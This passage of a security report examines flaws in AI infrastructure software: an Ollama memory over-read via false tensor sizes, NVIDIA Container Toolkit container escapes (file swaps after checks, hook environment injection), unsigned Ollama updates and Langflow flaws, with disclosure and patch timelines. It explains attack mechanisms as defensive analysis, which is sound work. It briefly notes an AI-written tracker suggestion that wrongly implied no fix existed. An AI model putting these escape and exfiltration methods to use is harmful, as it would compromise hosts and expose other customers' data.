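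The missing wrapper went unnoticed for two and a half years. Porat says this is because researchers tend to examine the code that loads data, while this mistake was in the code that saves it. LangChain gave him a $4,000 reward, after previously paying no more than $125.

### Bleeding Llama

Bleeding Llama, a memory leak in Ollama, let attackers read secrets by giving a false size in a model file. Ollama reads models from GGUF files, which list the size and position of each of the model's tensors, or blocks of numbers. When a user asks Ollama to create a new version of a model with its numbers stored at a different precision, Ollama reads each block, converts it and writes the result to a new file. Versions before 0.17.1 used the stated size without checking how much data the file actually contained.

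Suppose an attacker uploads a file whose list gives the size of a block as 1,000 bytes, though the file contains only 100. Ollama loads the 100 bytes into memory. The next 900 bytes of memory hold other data, perhaps part of another user's conversation and an API key. During the conversion, Ollama reads all 1,000 bytes, so the other data ends up in the new model. The attacker then uses Ollama's normal feature for publishing models to send the new model to a server they control, and recovers the text from the model's numbers.

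Ollama is written mostly in Go, a language that normally stops a program from reading past the end of its data. But the conversion code used Go's "unsafe" package, which bypasses this protection. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reports that the attack takes three requests, none of which needs a login.

The Hacker News's May 2026 article, whose byline is unconfirmed, explained these steps clearly but opened by saying that an attacker could leak the server's "entire process memory". In the narrower CVE description that the article quotes, Ollama reads past the end of one block of memory. An attacker gets whatever is stored nearby, so one attempt might produce an API key and another nothing useful. Dor Attias of Cyera, the company that named the flaw, said an attacker could learn "basically anything about the organization".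 This is most plausible on a busy server, especially one connected to a coding assistant, because the files and command results the assistant handles also pass through Ollama's memory.

### What the four cases have in common

Each program failed to verify something in the incoming data: a function to call in ShadowMQ, the name of a memory region in Triton, a reserved label in LangChain and a size in Ollama. None of the attacks required breaking encryption or guessing a password. Three also relied on features that worked as intended, since Triton is meant to let clients register memory, LangChain to rebuild saved objects and Ollama to publish models.

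ShadowMQ and the chain of Triton flaws that Wiz found gave attackers control of the server, while Bleeding Llama let them read memory but not run code. LangChain's flaw mainly exposed secrets, and attackers could run code only if the application took a further step.

Attackers also need different kinds of access for different flaws. A firewall that blocks untrusted connections to the server would stop direct attacks on the ZeroMQ connections, Triton and Ollama. It would protect LangChain much less, because the harmful record can arrive in a response from the application's own model.

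## Do the fixes work, and do they arrive in time?

A firewall does little against the flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, because the attack arrives inside a container that the operator runs. So operators depend on NVIDIA's updates, and the first update for the best-known flaw was incomplete.

When a container starts, the toolkit attaches NVIDIA's driver files and devices to it so that programs inside can use the machine's GPUs. The toolkit does this from the host, the machine that runs the containers, with full administrative rights and before all of the container's restrictions are in place. A mistake at this point can let a program inside the container take over the host, which security researchers call a container escape.

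An escape does the most harm on a machine that several customers share, because whoever controls the host can read every customer's data and models. Wiz found several cloud providers where this was possible. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster used by many customers.

### A file swapped after the check

Wiz reported the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA fixed it that month in version 1.16.2. The Hacker News, in an article whose byline is unconfirmed, reported a severity score of 9.0 and said Wiz was withholding the technical details to hinder attackers. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists a score of 8.3, which is high rather than critical.

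Wiz published the details in February 2025. The toolkit checked some files and used them a moment later, on the assumption that nothing had changed in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The files were libraries that some containers carry so that newer software can run on an older driver, and the toolkit made them appear in the container's main library folder. The attack worked like this:

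1. The toolkit looked through a folder in the container and listed the items to attach. Everything on the list was inside the container, so it passed the check.
2. The toolkit attached the first item. The attacker had arranged for this item to land on top of the folder that the toolkit had just checked, which replaced the folder's contents.
3. The toolkit went on to the next name on its list. During the check that name had belonged to an ordinary file, but it now belonged to a link pointing outside the container.
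4. The toolkit followed the link without checking again, and attached the host's entire file system to the container.

The attacker could then read every file on the host but not change any. Wiz got around this limit through the connection that Docker, a program that manages containers, uses to receive commands. The connection still worked, so Wiz used it to create a new container with full rights over the host. Google's gVisor, which isolates containers more strictly, also exposed host files, although Wiz found that the last step might need adjusting on some Linux systems.

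### The bypass

Version 1.16.2 of the toolkit restricted the use of links. In *CVE-2025-23359*, a message to a security mailing list, Huawei employee Yupeng (2025) explained that an attacker could get past the restriction with shared storage and careful timing. NVIDIA's own security team had also noticed the gap. A Trend Micro researcher reported it separately on 11 February 2025, according to Zero Day Initiative's advisory on the toolkit's mount_files function (2025). NVIDIA announced the repaired version, 1.17.4, the same day.

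Operators who had installed 1.16.2 promptly were therefore exposed for another four and a half months, with good reason to think they were safe. People at three companies found the gap, so an attacker could have found it too, but none is known to have used it.

Lakshmanan (2025) covered the bypass on 12 February in *Researchers Find New Exploit Bypassing Patched NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability*. His account matches Wiz's, including the read-only limit and the way around it.

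The Hacker News (2025) returned to the subject in April with a more confusing article, based on an analysis by Trend Micro. It reports both that version 1.17.4 fixed the bypass and that the flaw affects version 1.17.4. Both are true, because 1.17.4 is safe only while one optional feature stays off. That feature lets the toolkit use a container's own compatibility libraries again. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* describes another way to use these libraries but warns that this alternative may make some containers less portable, so an operator could have a practical reason to turn on the risky feature.

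Much of the April article was not new, since Wiz had described the incomplete patch two months earlier. The warning about the optional feature was more useful. Trend Micro had also found that containers with a certain storage setting could leave so many stale entries on the host that administrators could no longer log in. The article gave the bypass a score of 9.0, up from 8.3 in February, without explaining the change. MITRE's record now links to the article and tags it "exploit", although the article contains no attack code.

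### NVIDIAScape

NVIDIAScape, Wiz's name for CVE-2025-23266, is a flaw in a different part of the toolkit. While a container starts, the toolkit runs small helper programs called hooks on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of these hooks inherited environment variables from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. A standard Linux variable makes a program load extra code before doing its own work. An attacker could set that variable in an image and point it to code in the same image, which the hook would then run with full rights over the host.

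Wiz demonstrated the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its fix, version 1.17.8, on 15 July, and Wiz posted a complete working example two days later. That left operators far less time to patch than they had in 2024, when Wiz held back the details for months. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a CISA assessment from 18 July that lists no known exploitation.

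The Hacker News (2025), in a July article whose byline is unconfirmed, described the mechanism accurately. It also cited Wiz as saying that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, but that figure isn't in Wiz's technical report. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that outsiders could attack that many environments, because an attacker first has to get a malicious image onto the machine by tricking a developer, tampering with a store of images or renting space on a service that runs customers' containers. Wiz therefore advised operators to start by patching machines that run images from untrusted sources, whether or not those machines are exposed to the internet.

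Some operators avoided the 2024 flaw without updating because they used the Container Device Interface, a different way of giving containers access to hardware. The interface didn't protect them from NVIDIAScape if their toolkit was older than version 1.17.5.

The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026, and it was again a file check that an attacker could outrun.

| Flaw | Made public | Mistake | Fixed in version |
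|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Files could change after the check | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The same, despite the first fix | 1.17.4, with one feature off |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A hook accepted settings from the container | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Something could change after a check | 1.19.1 |

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list a related flaw, CVE-2024-0134, in which links created during start-up could lead out of the container. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.0. The updates fixed specific flaws, but the toolkit still has full rights over the host while handling files that a stranger may control, so more flaws of this kind are likely. Wiz recommends a second barrier, such as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system kernel. Wiz sells tools for finding vulnerable machines, but following this advice doesn't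 require buying them.

### When the provider makes the repair

A company that runs its own GPU machines has to install each of these updates itself. A cloud AI provider runs the vulnerable software for its customers, so one repair can protect all of them.

Some services fall in between. Wiz (2024) reported on 2 October 2024 that Amazon had released new machine images with the repaired toolkit, less than a week after the CVE appeared. Customers still had to move their machines to the new images. The 2026 flaw took longer to fix in Amazon's own version of Linux. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to 1 July and the repaired package to 20 July.

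Wiz reports that similar container escapes "allowed access to sensitive customer data" at the model-hosting service Replicate and the cloud company DigitalOcean. The wording doesn't make clear whether researchers opened other customers' data or only showed that they could.

An attacker got into NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) dates the first known intrusion to the early morning of 29 November 2026. The attacker reached a container through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver, the software the operating system uses to control the chip. Investigators later found malicious code on some hypervisors, the programs that run customers' virtual machines. Some virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system.

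NHN Cloud hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, or identified the driver flaw. KBY Technologies suggests that the attacker may have gone through the driver itself, since drivers have extensive rights on the host, but presents this as its own interpretation. Nobody has linked the breach to the Container Toolkit. As of 7 December, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

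The company blocked the attacker's routes, isolated the affected systems, installed patches and replaced credentials. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they couldn't check the repair. They learned of the breach from a notice published a week after the first known intrusion. Operators elsewhere can't tell from the notice whether their own driver has the same flaw.

Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers, but they can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported in October that a Linux flaw let a virtual machine read its host's memory. The attack worked in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers also ran code on a host, but only in a laboratory.

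### Ollama's updater and the 90-day deadline

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it. When the time is up, they publish the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and publication lets users protect themselves but also informs attackers.

Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security company Striga reported two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater on 27 January 2026. He told Help Net Security (*Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*) that he never got a reply from Ollama's security address, and that one maintainer acknowledged the report and then stopped responding. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, took over the case after five weeks and published its advisory on 29 April, 92 days after the first report (CERT Polska, 2026).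 Ollama's maintainers had given no public explanation, whereas Anyscale had at least argued for leaving Ray unchanged.

Ollama for Windows downloads and installs updates without asking the user. The function that should verify an update's digital signature, which proves who made the file, accepts any file (CVE-2026-42248). The server's reply can also influence where the updater saves the download (CVE-2026-42249). An attacker who controls the reply can place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login.

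The hard part for an attacker is controlling the reply, which requires breaking into Ollama's update system, already having a foothold on the victim's computer, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. Finding an Ollama server on the internet isn't enough to use these flaws.

The Hacker News covered them in May, in its article on Bleeding Llama. It gave two ranges of affected versions, 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 from CERT Polska and 0.12.10 to 0.22.0 from Dmitruk, without explaining the difference. CERT Polska listed only versions it considered tested and confirmed, and warned that others "might also be vulnerable". Striga searched the code of every release up to 0.22.0 and found the same faults in all of them. The next release, 0.23.0, had no fix either.

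The article left out CERT Polska's warning, so someone with version 0.18 could have read the shorter range and thought they were safe. Striga's range is the better guide because the faulty functions stayed the same in all of those releases. The article also covers Bleeding Llama, which version 0.17.1 fixes, but that version still has both updater flaws.

Hartmann (2026) reported in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* that the maintainers added a fix to Ollama's main code on 11 May, 12 days after CERT Polska's advisory and 104 days after Striga's first report. The timing suggests that publicity helped. But the fix wasn't yet in a version that users could install, and CERT Polska's advisory doesn't name a fixed release. Users who followed the advice to turn off automatic updates would also have to install the repaired version themselves.

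Researchers don't always publish as soon as a deadline passes. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a stranger crash Ollama. The organisation reported the flaw in May 2025, announced in September that it intended to publish, and published in July 2026, more than 13 months after the report. Its only advice was to restrict who can interact with Ollama.

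### From disclosure to attack

Attackers can move much faster than any of these schedules. The first recorded attempt to exploit CVE-2026-33626, a flaw in the inference engine LMDeploy, came about 12.5 hours after disclosure. An administrator who waited overnight to update could have been too late, though the recorded attempt doesn't show that anyone broke into a working server.

Langflow has a longer record, with six entries in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, the latest added in August 2026. Neither those entries nor the 360 detections in Lakshmanan's September article show how many servers attackers broke into.

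The two critical flaws that Khandelwal covered in The Hacker News in November affect every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Neither was in the catalog. Langflow released the only fix, version 1.13.0, on 22 October. IBM, which handles the project's vulnerability reports, published its bulletin six days later, so operators who updated at once were protected before the flaws became public. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as the fix but still had both flaws, so installing the newest release in the 1.12 series wasn't enough.

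By 2 November, Metasploit, a public collection of attack-testing tools, had a module for one of the two flaws. It connects to a Langflow server without a password and lists the available tools, but runs no commands. The module's author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's, and had tested the module on 1.8.4 with automatic login on. That setting, which makes every visitor an administrator, was still on by default in 1.12.8. IBM attributes one of the flaws in its bulletin to an incomplete earlier fix to automatic login, but doesn't say whether turning automatic login off protects a server.

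The update also takes some preparation. Version 1.13 turns off automatic login by default, so operators who relied on it have to set up an account with a password before updating. Langflow's documentation warns that people who get locked out and reinstall the program can permanently lose their work. Some operators may reasonably want to test the update before installing it, which gives attackers more time.

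### What an operator can learn from a patch article

Operators can learn from an article about a patch which product has a flaw and which version the maker considered safe on the day of publication, but the version advice goes out of date. The September 2024 article on the Container Toolkit recommends 1.16.2, and anyone who follows that advice today will install a version with several known container escape flaws.

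Version numbers in vulnerability reports can be wrong from the start. For NVIDIAScape, The Hacker News listed 25.3.1 as the fixed version of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz's report lists 25.3.1 as affected, but its instructions for older versions treat that version as safe, so the listing is probably a mistake.

Vulnerability trackers can mislead operators too. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that toolkit version 1.19.1 fixes the 2026 flaw. OffSeq's entry, which uses data from 13 November 2026, lists no fixed version and includes a suggestion, labelled as AI-written, to wait for one. By then, Amazon had been distributing a repaired package for almost four months. OffSeq also records no attacks on the flaw but warns that this "is not evidence of safety".

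Operators also have to check what their machines run, because the toolkit may have come with a cloud company's machine image or another package, and someone may have turned on the feature that makes version 1.17.4 vulnerable. An update doesn't undo an earlier break-in. If an attacker had used Ollama's updater to plant a program in the Windows Startup folder, the program would run at every login until someone deleted it.
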